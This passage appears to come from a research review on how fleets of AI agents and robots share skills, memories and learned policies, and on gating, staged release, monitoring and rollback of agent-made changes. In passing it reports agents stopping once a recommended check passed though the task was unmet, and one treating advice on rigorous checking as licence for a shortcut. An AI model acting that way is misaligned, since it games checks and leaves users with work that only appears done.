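Broader experience helped Hermes and Codex a great deal, Memento slightly, and MemP and EvoSkill not at all. The handwritten skills alone scored between 52.4% and 58.4% depending on the system that ran them, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Five tasks also provide more experience than one, as well as more varied experience, so five similar tasks might have helped almost as much.

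In another test, Belikova and colleagues gave the presentation and spreadsheet skills to four editors, and the version based on more tasks did better in all eight comparisons. This result is more consistent, but each comparison used only three new tasks.

The results suggest that a fix shouldn't be promoted just because it worked where the agent found it. After learning from one task, EvoSkill improved by 14.9 points on that task but got worse by 2.7 points on new ones. MemP improved by 13.9 points on its training task and by only 2.5 on new ones. An agent on a single laptop sees only the improvement on the task it learned from.

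Skills based on records from several language models also did better, reaching 73.1% accuracy on test tasks, against 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's records. A skill written from one model's records may include that model's particular habits and mistakes. A fleet that runs a small model on old laptops and a larger one on new laptops therefore has a reason to collect records from both before writing a common skill. The weaker models' records produced better skills for other models than the stronger models' records did. Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts contain useful lessons, but they don't test this explanation.

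### Moving a skill to another job

Some differences justify separate versions of a skill. When Belikova and colleagues improved the PDF skill on project managers' tasks, scores on other project-management tasks rose by 11.7 points. The version for data scientists raised scores on data scientists' tasks by 6.2 points. Swapping the two versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers use PDFs to prepare summaries for executives, while data scientists extract data from them, so advice that suits one job hinders the other. The researchers report these figures only for the PDF skill.

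An average over both jobs would hide the harm. If half of a company's PDF tasks belong to each job and everyone receives the project managers' version, the average gain is between 2.1 and 3.5 points. The rollout looks like a modest success, although half of the tasks now go worse. Giving each job its own version raises the average gain to about 9 points. The same arithmetic applied to the two versions of the VPN client, but here the difference is in the work rather than the laptop, so an inventory of hardware and software would not show it.

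Even a handwritten skill can do harm when it isn't transferred. AFTER's skills raised the share of tasks that models completed in full by 2.8 percentage points on average. But GPT-5.4 Mini completed 60.0% of infrastructure tasks without a skill, 43.7% with the handwritten skills and 48.7% with a version written by another model. GPT-5.4 Mini's average over all six roles rose by 0.9 points with the model-written skills.

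A good skill can also save work, so withholding it can leave agents doing more work than necessary. On a task about detecting delays in a data stream, an improved skill cut Claude's token use (the amount of text it read and wrote) from 521,000 to 195,000. On a presentation task, however, an improved skill raised a smaller model's token use from 335,500 to 476,500.

### Lessons that look relevant

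In AFTER, the researchers decide which skill goes with which task. On a real fleet, an agent or a search program has to choose, usually by looking for stored text that resembles the new request. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested this kind of choice with programming agents. For each of six benchmarks, they built a pool of memories from the other benchmarks and gave the agent the three that best matched its task. The memories came in four formats:

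- trajectories, which list every command and its output;
- workflows, which keep only the reusable commands;
- summaries, which describe what happened and why;
- insights, which give general advice without naming files or other details.

GPT-5-mini's average share of tasks solved within three attempts rose from 52.3% to 53.4% with trajectories, 53.8% with workflows, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with insights. But trajectories lowered the score on tasks in a computer terminal from 31.5% to 27.0%, and trajectories and workflows each lowered the score on machine-learning research tasks from 66.7% to 58.3%. The drop on the research tasks probably comes from a single task, because all the scores on that benchmark are whole twelfths.

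Kim and colleagues examined cases in which the agent succeeded without memory and failed with it. Some agents relied too heavily on a memory that only looked similar to the task. Others stopped after passing a check that a memory recommended, although the check did not cover what the task required. Others applied a practice that is usually good but broke the task's rules. In one case, an agent used R's way of writing files in a C++ program.

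More elaborate methods did worse than choosing memories by text similarity. Across three benchmarks, the agent solved 58.4% of tasks without memory and 63.0% with memories chosen by text similarity. It solved 59.8% when a model picked the three most helpful memories from 20 candidates, and 60.8% when a model rewrote the memories for the new task. An agent may not know at the start of a task what problem it will run into, so even a capable model has trouble choosing the right advice in advance.

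Kim and colleagues also tried giving models memories from other models. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 did best with their own memories, while Qwen3-Coder did equally well with its own and GPT-5-mini's. This seems to conflict with AFTER, but Kim and colleagues replaced one model's memories with another's, while Belikova and colleagues combined several models' records before writing a skill. Unlike replacement, combining records can remove habits that only one model has.

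Text similarity fails worst when two requests use nearly the same words for opposite goals. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heating tin until it melts and cooling it until it solidifies. Its clearest case of harm comes from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments in which some wrong actions lose points. On tasks that involve finding a living thing, an agent without memory succeeded. Hermes, an open-source agent framework with its own memory (not the system of the same name in AFTER), retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal, followed it word for word and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another.

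Hermes also did badly in a simulation of everyday phone and computer apps, where it completed 35.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.9% for a plain agent without memory. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to wrongly recalled experience. But Hermes is a complete agent framework, so something other than its memory could also explain the gap. All the other memory systems they tested on those tasks did better than the agent without memory.

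A cleaner test removes one feature from a single system. Zhu and colleagues' own system, STRATA, links memories with opposite goals, so that retrieving one also brings up the other with a warning not to confuse the two. STRATA scored 78.7 on ScienceWorld without these links, 89.8 with links that the researchers placed by hand, and 96.7 with links from an automatic rule. On website tasks, which contain few opposite actions, the rule added only 1.8 points.

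The ScienceWorld test has 23 tasks. Changing one task's score from −100 to 100 moves the average by 8.7 points, so a gain of 18 points could come from two tasks. The rule also relies on a list the researchers supplied, which contains only two pairs of opposites: heating and cooling, and creating and deleting. Neither pair is obviously related to finding a living thing. A company could add pairs such as "enable" and "disable", but it would have to think of each pair before the confusion occurred.

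### Do abstract lessons travel more safely?

Kim and colleagues conclude that more abstract lessons transfer better, and the ranking of their four formats is consistent with this. In one example, an agent hit an error because it followed a trajectory that called a data-processing library with an option the installed version no longer accepted. The agent succeeded when it was given an insight from the same benchmark, which was to read the evaluation code first and adapt to changes in libraries. When Kim and colleagues classified the tasks that agents had solved only with the help of insights, specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. Most came from working habits such as inspecting before editing and testing afterwards.

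The formats differ in length and layout as well as abstraction, so Kim and colleagues also compared insights with each other. They measured how easily a model could guess the original task from each insight, then compared the most revealing 30% with the least revealing 30%. The less revealing insights did better on all three benchmarks, but by only 1.1 points on average, which is weak support for a general rule.

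Abstract advice also fails in its own way. Kim and colleagues' failure cases include false confidence and misapplied good practices, both involving advice general enough to sound right anywhere. In one case, an agent took an insight about rigorous checking as permission for a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues see a trade-off in which abstract advice is safer but less helpful, while concrete procedures both help more and do more damage because an agent can carry them out directly.

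A third option is to keep the concrete steps and state when they apply. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with a system that stores corrections to failed actions. For example, an agent asked to find people aged at least 18 might write a database query for ages above 18. The system tries an edited query from the same starting point, confirms that the result improves, and saves the correction with the condition that it applies only when the request includes the boundary value.

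Pu and colleagues then gave the agent look-alike tasks on which the old correction was wrong, such as finding people strictly above 18. When the agent's memory held concrete corrections with their conditions, using it made the outcome worse in 11.8% of uses. Deleting the conditions, with nothing else changed, nearly tripled that rate, to 34.2%. ReasoningBank, an earlier system that stores general strategies, had a rate of 27.6%, but this comparison is loose because the systems differ in other ways, including a trained component that lets the newer one ignore its memory.

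This suggests that abstraction helps when it removes details that don't transfer, but hurts when it also removes the conditions for using a skill. Zhao and colleagues' agents removed a condition when they turned "Go back before a new search" into a rule for every results page. In the VPN example, an agent can share even the new DNS address, as long as it includes the condition "if the entry lists the retired server".

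Conditions don't solve the whole problem. Pu and colleagues' system tested every correction where it arose, but its success rate was 67.4% on new requests in the original environment, such as the same database, and 52.6% in a different environment. When they shuffled the corrections so that valid ones were applied to the wrong decisions, a gain of 18.5 points disappeared and the agent did 1.1 points worse than with no retrieved corrections.

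### AECG: limiting and revising a skill's scope

A company also has to notice when a skill stops working, and then decide whether to restrict or rewrite it. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AECG*, built a system that does this for teams of language-model agents. A team's plan divides the whole task into stages, and individual agents do the work in each stage. AECG labels each lesson with the level at which it arose: the team, a stage or one agent's role. A skill keeps the label of the lesson behind it, and agents can retrieve it only for decisions at that level.

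AECG keeps two estimates of each skill's reliability. Both have the form (1 + S)/(2 + S + F), where S and F are weighted counts of successes and failures. In the slow estimate, the counts accumulate. In the fast estimate, AECG multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new result, so older results have less influence. Suppose a new skill succeeds 30 times and then, after a software update, fails five times, and each result has a weight of 1. The slow estimate falls from 0.97 to 0.84, while the fast one falls from 0.91 to 0.57. A fast estimate far below the slow one means that the skill has recently become worse. If the skill has never worked well, both estimates are low.

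Tian and colleagues tested how much the fast estimate helps by sabotaging four working skills. AECG reviewed a sabotaged skill after 3.8 uses on average, compared with 9.7 when it used the slow estimate alone. Sabotaged skills were involved in 6.4 failed uses with AECG, 17.9 with the slow estimate alone, and 31.2 when nothing triggered a review. When several skills need review, AECG starts with those that have clearly declined and that many later decisions depend on. After the sabotage, success was 4.3 points higher with this ranking than with a ranking by decline alone.

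The estimates depend on deciding which skill caused a failure. A success counts in favour of every skill the team used, but a failure counts against a skill only if two language-model judges independently attribute it to the same skill at the same level, with an average confidence of at least 0.70. This protects good skills from unfair blame, but it makes weak skills look better than they are. For example, if a skill succeeds in 60 of 100 uses and the judges agree on it in only ten of the 40 failures, AECG would estimate its reliability at about 85%, with every counted result at full weight. The gap between the fast and slow estimates can still reveal a decline, but neither estimate is a reliable measure of the skill's true success rate.

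The review then checks whether the failures share a context. If they do, AECG narrows the skill by adding a condition that excludes that context, without changing the steps. If the skill fails across different contexts, AECG repairs the steps and keeps the scope as it was. In the VPN example, if the skill failed only in the branch office, AECG would add a condition that excludes that office. If a new version of the VPN program had moved the configuration file on every laptop, AECG would repair the steps.

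AECG saves either change as a new version and replays past cases before activating it. The new version must avoid the problem in every stored failure it is tested on, and its success rate on past successes may be at most 5 points lower than the current version's. If no version passes, AECG withdraws the skill if the evidence strongly indicates that the skill now fails more often than it succeeds. Otherwise, it leaves the skill active and keeps monitoring it. The replay test is stricter than SkillClaw's because it separately checks cases that the old version handled well. It is also harder to run on a fleet, because the company would have to recreate the state of the laptop on which the fix failed, including its network, and often nobody has recorded that state.

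AECG had the best score in 11 of 12 combinations of team design and benchmark. Removing its labels hurt performance more than removing any other part that Tian and colleagues tested. When agents could retrieve lessons from any level, 36.5% of the lessons they used came from the wrong level. In one team design, success on ScienceWorld fell 16.89 points, from 68.18% to 51.29%. The same team reached 55.68% without any memory, so unrestricted sharing was worse than no sharing. On programming tasks, the team's score fell 8.34 points but stayed slightly above its result without memory.

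These scopes are levels within a team of agents, not types of device. The distinction between lessons from the overall plan and lessons from one agent's role is built into AECG, and the source of each lesson is known from the start. A company often can't tell in advance which differences between laptops affect a given fix. If it treated every combination of office, operating system and VPN version as a separate scope, many groups would have too little experience to learn from. The loss of 16.89 points therefore shows how much a known boundary can matter, but not how to find one. The narrowing step is closer to what a fleet needs because it uses observed failures to set a new boundary, although some devices have to fail first.

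### Simulated users and near-identical machines

Most of these experiments vary the task, the job or the model but keep the machine much the same. SkillClaw's eight users all worked in Linux containers. AFTER's tasks come with their own files and need only a few easily installed programs. ScienceWorld is a text simulation, so it has no hardware differences. The drop from 67.4% to 52.6% in Pu and colleagues' work is the closest measurement of the effect of changing the environment, but their environments were databases and code repositories, not computers that people had used and altered for years.

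Benchmarks also measure only the harm that their tests detect. Switching off the VPN's certificate check, for example, would pass any test that checked only whether the VPN connected. In a container, the next task can start from a clean copy, but on an employee's laptop the damage stays until somebody finds it, and by then the user may have made other changes that depend on it.

The size of the gains may not carry over to the best current agents either. Tian and colleagues ran their teams on GPT-4.1 mini, and Kim and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for most of their tests. Both models are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Belikova and colleagues found that skills helped weaker models more consistently than strong ones. A stronger model may need less advice and be better at rejecting bad advice, but none of these studies tests whether it would notice that a skill was wrong for the laptop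 it was running on.

Eight users would be a small sample even if they were real. If a company picked eight of its 10,000 laptops at random, there would be an 85% chance that none came from the branch office that has 200 of them. A new DNS address that doesn't work at that branch could then pass a nightly test on the eight, and all 200 branch laptops would have it by morning.

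## Experiments with robots that share a learned policy

Differences between individual machines matter more in the experiments with robots than in those with written skills. Two robots of the same model can differ in calibration and in how their joints move, and they store most of what they learn in the weights of a policy.

### What robots can share

Robots can share raw experience (camera images and records of their movements), model updates, or a whole policy. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares ten systems by what the robots share and how similar the robots have to be. Six of these systems illustrate how much both can vary.

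| System | What the robots share | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBot-Fleet | Camera images | The robot's design |
| Fleet-DAgger | Human corrections | The form of observations and actions |
| Four arms learning to open a door | Updates to a common part of the model | The common part only, since each arm keeps its own output layers |
| FLEET-MERGE | Weights of trained policies | The network's architecture |
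| Open X-Embodiment | Records of movements | A common description of the gripper's motion and the camera view |
| XHugWBC | One policy for the whole body | The order and meaning of observations and actions |

OpenBot-Fleet pooled images from 72 wheeled robots in different homes to train a model that recognises floors, and the model then performed better in places it had not seen. Fleet-DAgger (2023) assigns a limited number of human supervisors to the robots that have failed, are uncertain or face the highest risk, and uses the supervisors' corrections to update one policy for the whole fleet. FLEET-MERGE combines policies that robots trained on different tasks. Two networks can learn the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so plain averaging would mix unrelated units. FLEET-MERGE aligns the units before averaging. It performed over 50% better than the methods it was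 compared with, but its performance fell when the robots merged their policies less often.

Robots usually need to be least alike when they share raw experience, because each can still learn its own policy from it. In a simulated hunting task that Nguyen and colleagues describe, agents could share policies only if they were identical, but could share experience with any agent able to interpret it. A common format can let very different robots share experience. Open X-Embodiment collected movements from 22 types of robot by recording where the gripper went instead of what each joint did, and one policy trained on part of this data had an average success rate 50% higher than methods built for a single robot. XHugWBC's single policy controlled seven physical humanoids without further training. In simulation it earned about 85% of the reward of controllers made for each robot, so sharing had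 a drawback there, as pooling did in the timeout example.

None of the ten systems came with a study of how an unsafe update might spread, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

### How 96 robots learned from each other's successes

Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, trained policies on fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots. The five tasks were arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories into a box. Each policy began as a general model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. People demonstrated the task, then watched the robots and took over when something went wrong. These corrections raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0%.

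After that the people stopped supplying movements, and the robots learned from their own attempts:

1. Each robot attempts the task with the current policy. An operator marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the table.
2. Successful attempts go into a shared store. The system never imitates a failed attempt and uses it only to search the store.
3. From a failed attempt, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions, ending just before the robot stopped. It looks for the stretch of each successful attempt that matches best, keeps the ten closest and adds a second at either end. If one robot drops the lid of the phone box, the search should find other robots putting the lid on properly.
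4. The system trains the policy to reproduce the actions in the store, and picks the matching stretches more often than the rest.
5. After every 500 training steps, the new weights go to the cloud servers that run the policy for all the robots.

Each short stretch of action in the store has a priority, which determines how often training uses it. After every search, the system multiplies the old priority by 0.88 and adds the fraction of the stretch that lies inside a match. A new stretch starts at 0.5, so its priority rises to 1.44 after one full match and falls to 0.44 without a match. Training picks the matching stretch about 3.3 times as often. The priority of a stretch that matched every failure would level off near 8.3, and it would fall again once the policy stopped making that mistake.

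The search was essential. With 16 robots on phone packaging, the policy improved from 79.2% to 86.7%. When Yu and colleagues switched the search off and trained on all successes equally, it fell to 64.2%. A fleet can apparently get worse by copying its own successes, perhaps because most of them show things the policy already does well.

The method still requires human work. In one run with all 96 robots, which lasted just under seven hours excluding a lunch break, the fleet made 9,834 attempts while operators labelled attempts, reset tables and watched for danger. The method removes only the need for further skilled demonstrations and corrections, and the remaining work grows with the fleet. Twenty-two robots had a total of 30 faults, but the system restarted them while the others carried on, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time.

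### Large fleets improved and small ones got worse

Yu and colleagues gave every policy 120 trials, split between two robots that had contributed nothing to its training.

| Task | Before fleet learning | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Clothes folding | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
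| Stool assembly | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

These are strong results. In phone packaging, 118 successes in 120 trials is consistent with a true success rate between about 94% and 99.5%. Six people who did the same task by remote control succeeded in 75% of their attempts overall, with individual scores ranging from 5 to 19 out of 20.

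The smallest fleet ended with a lower success rate than it started with on every task. It succeeded in only two or three fewer trials for flowers and clothes, which could be chance, but in 34 fewer for phone packaging. Success at phone packaging rose with fleet size, to 70.8% with eight robots, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32 and 95.0% with 64. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet supplied both more experience and more variety. As with Belikova and colleagues' comparison of skills learned from one task or five, the experiment can't show whether the amount or the variety helped.

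In the earlier stage, in which people corrected the robots, success at stool assembly fell from 63.3% to 1.7% (from 76 successful trials to two) when all the corrections came from a single robot. With corrections from four robots, it rose to 80.0%. Using one robot's corrections for every robot is close to copying one laptop's fix to the whole fleet. Yu and colleagues suspect that the policy was overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. But they tested it only on other robots, so it may have worked well on the robot that supplied the corrections, or it may have worked badly on all of them.

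Learning on one robot can also improve on the shared policy. In a comparison method, a single robot kept the shared policy frozen and learned only limited corrections to its movements. On the two test robots, this averaged 85.0% over the five tasks, against 81.0% for the shared policy alone. The result isn't directly comparable with the stool failure, because this robot started from a policy that a fleet had already improved. Still, it suggests that an organisation can reduce the damage from a local adaptation by limiting how far it may depart from the shared version.

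### Same model, same site

All the robots were AgiBot G2s, and the training fleet worked at one site. For each task, the software cropped every robot's camera images at the same coordinates, which makes sense only if the tables and objects are laid out similarly. The test robots folded pink, green and blue shirts, the same colours as in the training data.

During the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. The final packaging policy nevertheless succeeded in 59 of 60 trials on each test robot. The study tested whether a policy carries over to another robot of the same model doing a practised task in a similar workplace. For the laptops, that would mean moving a fix to another machine of the same model on the same office network. The study did not test anything comparable to moving the fix to the branch office. Yu and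 colleagues leave mixed fleets and longer deployments to future work.

Each task also had its own policy, so training on stools could not change how a robot packed phones. When a company runs one policy for many tasks, training on one task can change how its robots do the others.

### Weights have no line for a precondition

A reviewer can question the conditions in a written skill or add another, but can't read any conditions in a policy's weights. A policy might depend on the height of the tables at the site where it trained, for example, and inspecting the weights would not reveal this. The organisation has to record the conditions separately, for instance in a list of the robot models, grippers and sites for which it allows the policy, and its release software has to enforce them. Such a list records where the policy was tested, so it may omit conditions that the policy depends on, such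 as table height.

An update to weights can also affect more tasks than an edit to text. Changing one line of a VPN skill does not change the text of the printer skill. But when one policy handles many tasks, those tasks share weights, so a training step that fixes one task can change the policy's behaviour on any of the others, and all of them need to be tested again.

One remedy is to give each skill its own weights. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated system that does this. Each skill module also has a version number, and the part that chooses between modules stays fixed. An engineer can then always look up which version was in control when a robot misbehaved. That doesn't prove the version was at fault, since the surroundings may have changed too.

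Separate modules can still interfere with each other. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues, four modules took turns, on a fixed schedule, controlling two robot arms to insert a peg into a hole. Each module had trained alone on the whole task. A module would often get the peg in, then have to hand over to another that lost it, and only 3.3% of attempts ended in success. Letting the successful module keep control raised this to 26.7% without changing any weights. A module that passes a test on its own therefore also needs testing with the modules it will work with.

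### Admission by statistics

Yu and colleagues describe no test that new weights had to pass before the robots used them. This may be acceptable during training, with operators watching, but it would be much riskier in a working factory, especially since four of the six altered training settings they tried on phone packaging left the policy worse than before.

A learned policy's performance varies from one attempt to the next, as do the positions of the objects, so a single test is less conclusive than it often is for ordinary software, where the same input produces the same output. Qin and colleagues therefore compare averages. Their gate runs the new and current versions for 30 fresh attempts each on the peg task and scores every attempt with a reward that counts partial progress. It admits the new version if its average reward is no more than 10% below the current version's.

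They tested the gate in four training runs of 13 rounds each. In three rounds of every run, they damaged the new version by adding random noise to its weights. The gate rejected all 12 damaged versions. This result was almost certain, because they had chosen enough noise to cause losses well over 10%, and the measured losses ranged from 16.0% to 36.4%.

The gate also rejected nine of the 40 versions that nobody had damaged, or 22.5%. Two runs had none of these rejections, and the other two had four and five out of ten. Some of the rejections may have been correct, because ordinary training can make a policy worse, but Qin and colleagues had no independent way to tell which versions had declined.

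Chance could explain some of the apparent drops in performance. If rewards vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 30% of their average, the difference between two averages of 30 attempts has a standard error of 30% × √(2/30), or about 7.7%. A new version exactly as good as the old one would then appear more than 10% worse about one time in ten. With 120 attempts per version, this would happen about one time in 200.

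More attempts take more time, but a fleet can divide them among its robots. One robot would need four hours to make 60 phone-packaging attempts at about four minutes each. Sixty robots could make one attempt each in a few minutes, and the results would also reflect differences between the robots. However, 30 of them would be running the untried version.

The 10% allowance is measured only against the previous version, so three successive versions could each be 9% worse than the last and all pass, for a total loss of about 25%. A second comparison with a fixed earlier version would catch this.

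How well a gate works also depends on what it measures. A gate that counted only violations would have admitted the safety layer built by Qin and colleagues, which blocked dangerous movements and removed at least 98% of violations on five of the six tasks. The layer did so mostly by stopping the robot. The researchers had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and the layer replaced between 75% and 100% of all actions with no movement. No task succeeded with the layer on. On most tasks the policies could not succeed without it either, but on the peg task success fell from 2% to zero.

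Even a careful test of one trained policy provides little evidence of how well the training method works. Three runs of the same method on the peg task, differing only in their random starting conditions, peaked at 23.3%, 70.0% and 73.3%. Yu and colleagues report one trained policy for each fleet size, so a company that repeated their training could get a noticeably different result and would have to test its own policy.

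### When a bad version gets through

In a separate set of runs, Qin and colleagues admitted every version and relied on rollback. The system restored the previous version whenever the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses came in one run, where the reward fell by 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%. The detector missed them because each drop was below the 15% threshold. On some modules, serious damage to the weights lowers the reward by less than that.

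Rollback didn't speed up recovery either. Performance returned to normal after about one round, and in 11 of 12 cases it recovered just as fast when the system kept the damaged version and continued training. A fleet that isn't training continuously can't recover that way, so rollback should help more there. With the gate in place, performance didn't drop on average, so it makes sense to test first and keep rollback for what the test misses.

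Restoring a robot's old weights restores only its old behaviour. It doesn't undo physical damage, such as objects the robot has dropped and broken in the meantime. The old behaviour may also no longer work if the robot or its surroundings have changed since it was learned. For example, a company that has fitted new grippers can't assume that last month's policy is safe to return to.

### Trying a new version under the same certificate

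Trials are harder on robots that need a certificate, because the certificate can refer to a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the certified software that changes whenever the software does. Installing a new version for a trial then changes the robot's identity, and the operator may have to certify it again. A fleet of a million vehicles updated once a week would have a million identity changes a week.

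*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing the hash from the names of a robot's skills, its rules and some other fixed settings, but not from the skills' version numbers. Replacing version 1.0.0 of "grasp" with version 1.1.0 then leaves the identity unchanged, while adding a new skill changes it. In a trial, the system checks the new version, replays past work with it in the background, and then lets it run provisionally while the old version stays on record. The new version becomes active if the measurements are good enough; otherwise the system discards it.

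Qin, Boukhers and colleagues ran 100 trials on a simulated robot arm, and the identity never changed because they left version numbers out of the hash, as they more or less concede. When they included version numbers, every trial produced three different identities. Their crash test is more informative. They made the monitoring code fail partway through each of 50 trials, and the system returned to the old version every time. Without the recovery code, the new version stayed active in all 50. These were software errors, which are easier to notice than a robot that has begun to grip too hard.

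The proposal makes trials less demanding by narrowing what the certificate covers. A later version of "grasp" could use much more force under the same identity, and Qin, Boukhers and colleagues acknowledge that other checks would have to catch this. Their 30-second trial, with five grasp requests, was too short to do so reliably. If a new version dropped one object in ten, all five grasps would still succeed 59% of the time. The trial would need 29 successful grasps in a row to bring the chance of missing such a fault below 5%.

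## Observation of deployed systems: staged release, monitoring and rollback

A company that gives a new version to a few hundred devices and watches them is much more likely to see an occasional fault than one that runs a five-grasp trial. Internet companies and Microsoft have released ordinary software this way for years, and several have published their methods and results. Until recently, people started nearly all of those releases. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites Guillermo Rauch, head of the hosting company Vercel, who said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of Vercel's roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of those deployments are previews, so the figure is better evidence of who starts changes than of what reaches customers.

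### A staged release of the VPN fix

Suppose the company wants to offer the agent's VPN script to all 10,000 laptops. A staged release could go like this:

1. The company picks 300 laptops at random as a pilot group, and another 300 that it will watch in the same way but leave unchanged.
2. It saves the VPN configuration file on each pilot laptop and then sends the script.
3. It waits long enough for people to restart their laptops, work from home and come back to the office.
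4. It compares the two groups on VPN failures, crashes and calls to the help desk.
5. If the pilot group does no worse, the script goes to 2,000 laptops and later to everyone, with a check each time. If the pilot group does worse, the company stops the release and restores the saved files. If the result is unclear, it waits longer.

Companies release changes at very different speeds. According to its annual letter, the payments company Stripe (2024) tries each change in a mock environment, then on a single machine, and then on 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of real traffic, pausing to observe the effects. According to paddo, Vercel moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users at six hours a stage, while Amazon takes most of a week to go from one machine to every region. Microsoft's cloud service Azure uses three preliminary environments, then lightly used regions, then busier ones. It then updates the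 remaining regions, which come in pairs, one half of the pairs before the other.

### What 300 laptops without a failure prove

If a fix fails on a fraction p of all laptops, the chance of seeing no failures in a pilot of 300 randomly chosen laptops is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, this is about 5%. A company that sees no failures in the pilot can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 100 failures on 10,000 laptops. For larger pilots with no failures, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of devices.

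The bound is much weaker for any part of the fleet that the pilot barely touched.

| Group | Laptops in the fleet | Expected number in the pilot | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All laptops | 10,000 | 300 | 1%, or 100 laptops |
| Laptops that list the retired DNS server | 300 | 9 | 28%, or 85 laptops |
| One laptop model, 2% of the fleet | 200 | 6 | 39%, or 79 laptops |

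In the middle row, the detection script runs on all 300 pilot laptops, but the repair runs only where the script finds the fault, which should be about nine of them. The other 291 show that the script leaves healthy laptops alone but provide no evidence about the repair.

The last row also depends on luck. A random pilot has about a 15% chance of including three or fewer laptops of that model, and if three run the fix without a failure, the model's failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 63%. So the company should select a set number of devices of each type for the pilot. If 59 laptops of the model run the fix without a failure, that upper bound falls to 5%. Doing this for 20 types takes 1,180 laptops, more than a tenth of the fleet, which is probably too many for a pilot.

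Many repairs can be tested on far fewer laptops. A script that expects a file in one place will fail on every laptop that keeps it elsewhere, so one such laptop is enough to reveal the fault. The company could start with one or two laptops of each type, which would catch repairs that always fail on a type, and then add more to look for faults that occur only sometimes. Since such a pilot overrepresents rare types, the company has to weight the results by each type's share of the fleet before it estimates an overall failure rate.

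### Unchanged devices as a yardstick

More laptops lose their VPN connections on a Monday morning than on a Sunday, so a pilot that starts on a Monday will look bad unless the company compares it with other laptops on the same Monday. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this kind of comparison for every code and configuration change entering production at Meta. An engineer writes one query, such as the rate of failed requests, and the system applies it both to the machines with the change and to a matched group without it. Daily and weekly patterns then affect both groups alike. A fixed limit, such as an error rate below 1%, is still useful for catching gross failures.

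The comparison needs a fair number of devices. If 5% of laptops lose their VPN connection in an ordinary week and each group has 30 laptops, the pilot's rate would have to be about 11 percentage points higher for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 300 laptops in each group, the required gap is 3.5 points, and with 3,000 it is 1.1 points. For this reason, KL and colleagues let engineers switch off particular checks in the smallest stages. The first stages of a release therefore mainly catch drastic failures and usually miss a fix that adds two points to the failure rate.

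False alarms were Meta's biggest ongoing burden in running its checks. Some thresholds were too tight, some groups were too small, and some checks reacted to faults in services that the team didn't own. Engineers who saw mostly false alarms stopped investigating. Meta then measured each check, showed its owner the results, and let the owner run a revised check on 30 days of past data before using it. In one year the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures by hand and found that the company's figure was only 0.5% too low.

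Most teams never changed the default check, so improving the default did more good than helping teams write better custom ones. The same would probably be true of agents on laptops, where few administrators will write a separate test for every script. However, a falling false-positive rate isn't enough to show that the checks are good because, as KL and colleagues acknowledge, a check loose enough never to fire catches nothing.

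Agents also make the comparison harder because they keep changing the laptops they run on. An agent in the comparison group may work out the same VPN repair by itself, which makes the two groups look alike and hides the script's benefit. It may also make an unrelated change that breaks the connection. The company has to either pause such adaptations in the comparison group or record them in enough detail to account for them.

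### Why frequent checks mislead

A conventional statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if someone looks at the data once, at a time fixed in advance. A company watching a release wants to look every few minutes and stop at the first sign of trouble. The measured difference between two identical groups fluctuates by chance, so each additional look increases the probability of a false alarm.

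*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) presents the method Netflix developed for this problem. In simulations with no real difference, conventional tests applied repeatedly as data came in raised false alarms in 64 of 100 runs in one case and 57 of 100 in another, while the sequential tests raised none.

A sequential test stays valid however often the company checks the results. The simplest kind works like a fair bet. Suppose the pilot and comparison groups are the same size, so that if the fix makes no difference, each new VPN failure is equally likely to come from either group. The company starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 for each failure in the pilot group and by 0.5 for each failure in the comparison group. Because these multipliers average 1, the score has no tendency to grow if the fix makes no difference, and the chance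 that it ever reaches 20 and causes a false alarm is at most one in 20, or 5%. The company can therefore check after every failure and stop the release if the score reaches 20.

If every failure comes from the pilot group, the score passes 20 at the eighth failure. If four in five do, it takes about 16 failures. Suppose each group has 300 laptops, the normal failure rate is 5% a week, and the fix raises it to 20% in the pilot group. There would then be about 75 failures a week across both groups, and the test would typically stop the release after a day and a half.

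Netflix's tests are more refined and have far more data. They caught two real regressions after 65 and 11 seconds, where Netflix's earlier approach would have needed more than 30 minutes. The same test takes longer on rare types of device because data from them arrives more slowly, and a fleet of 10,000 laptops would have a similar problem.

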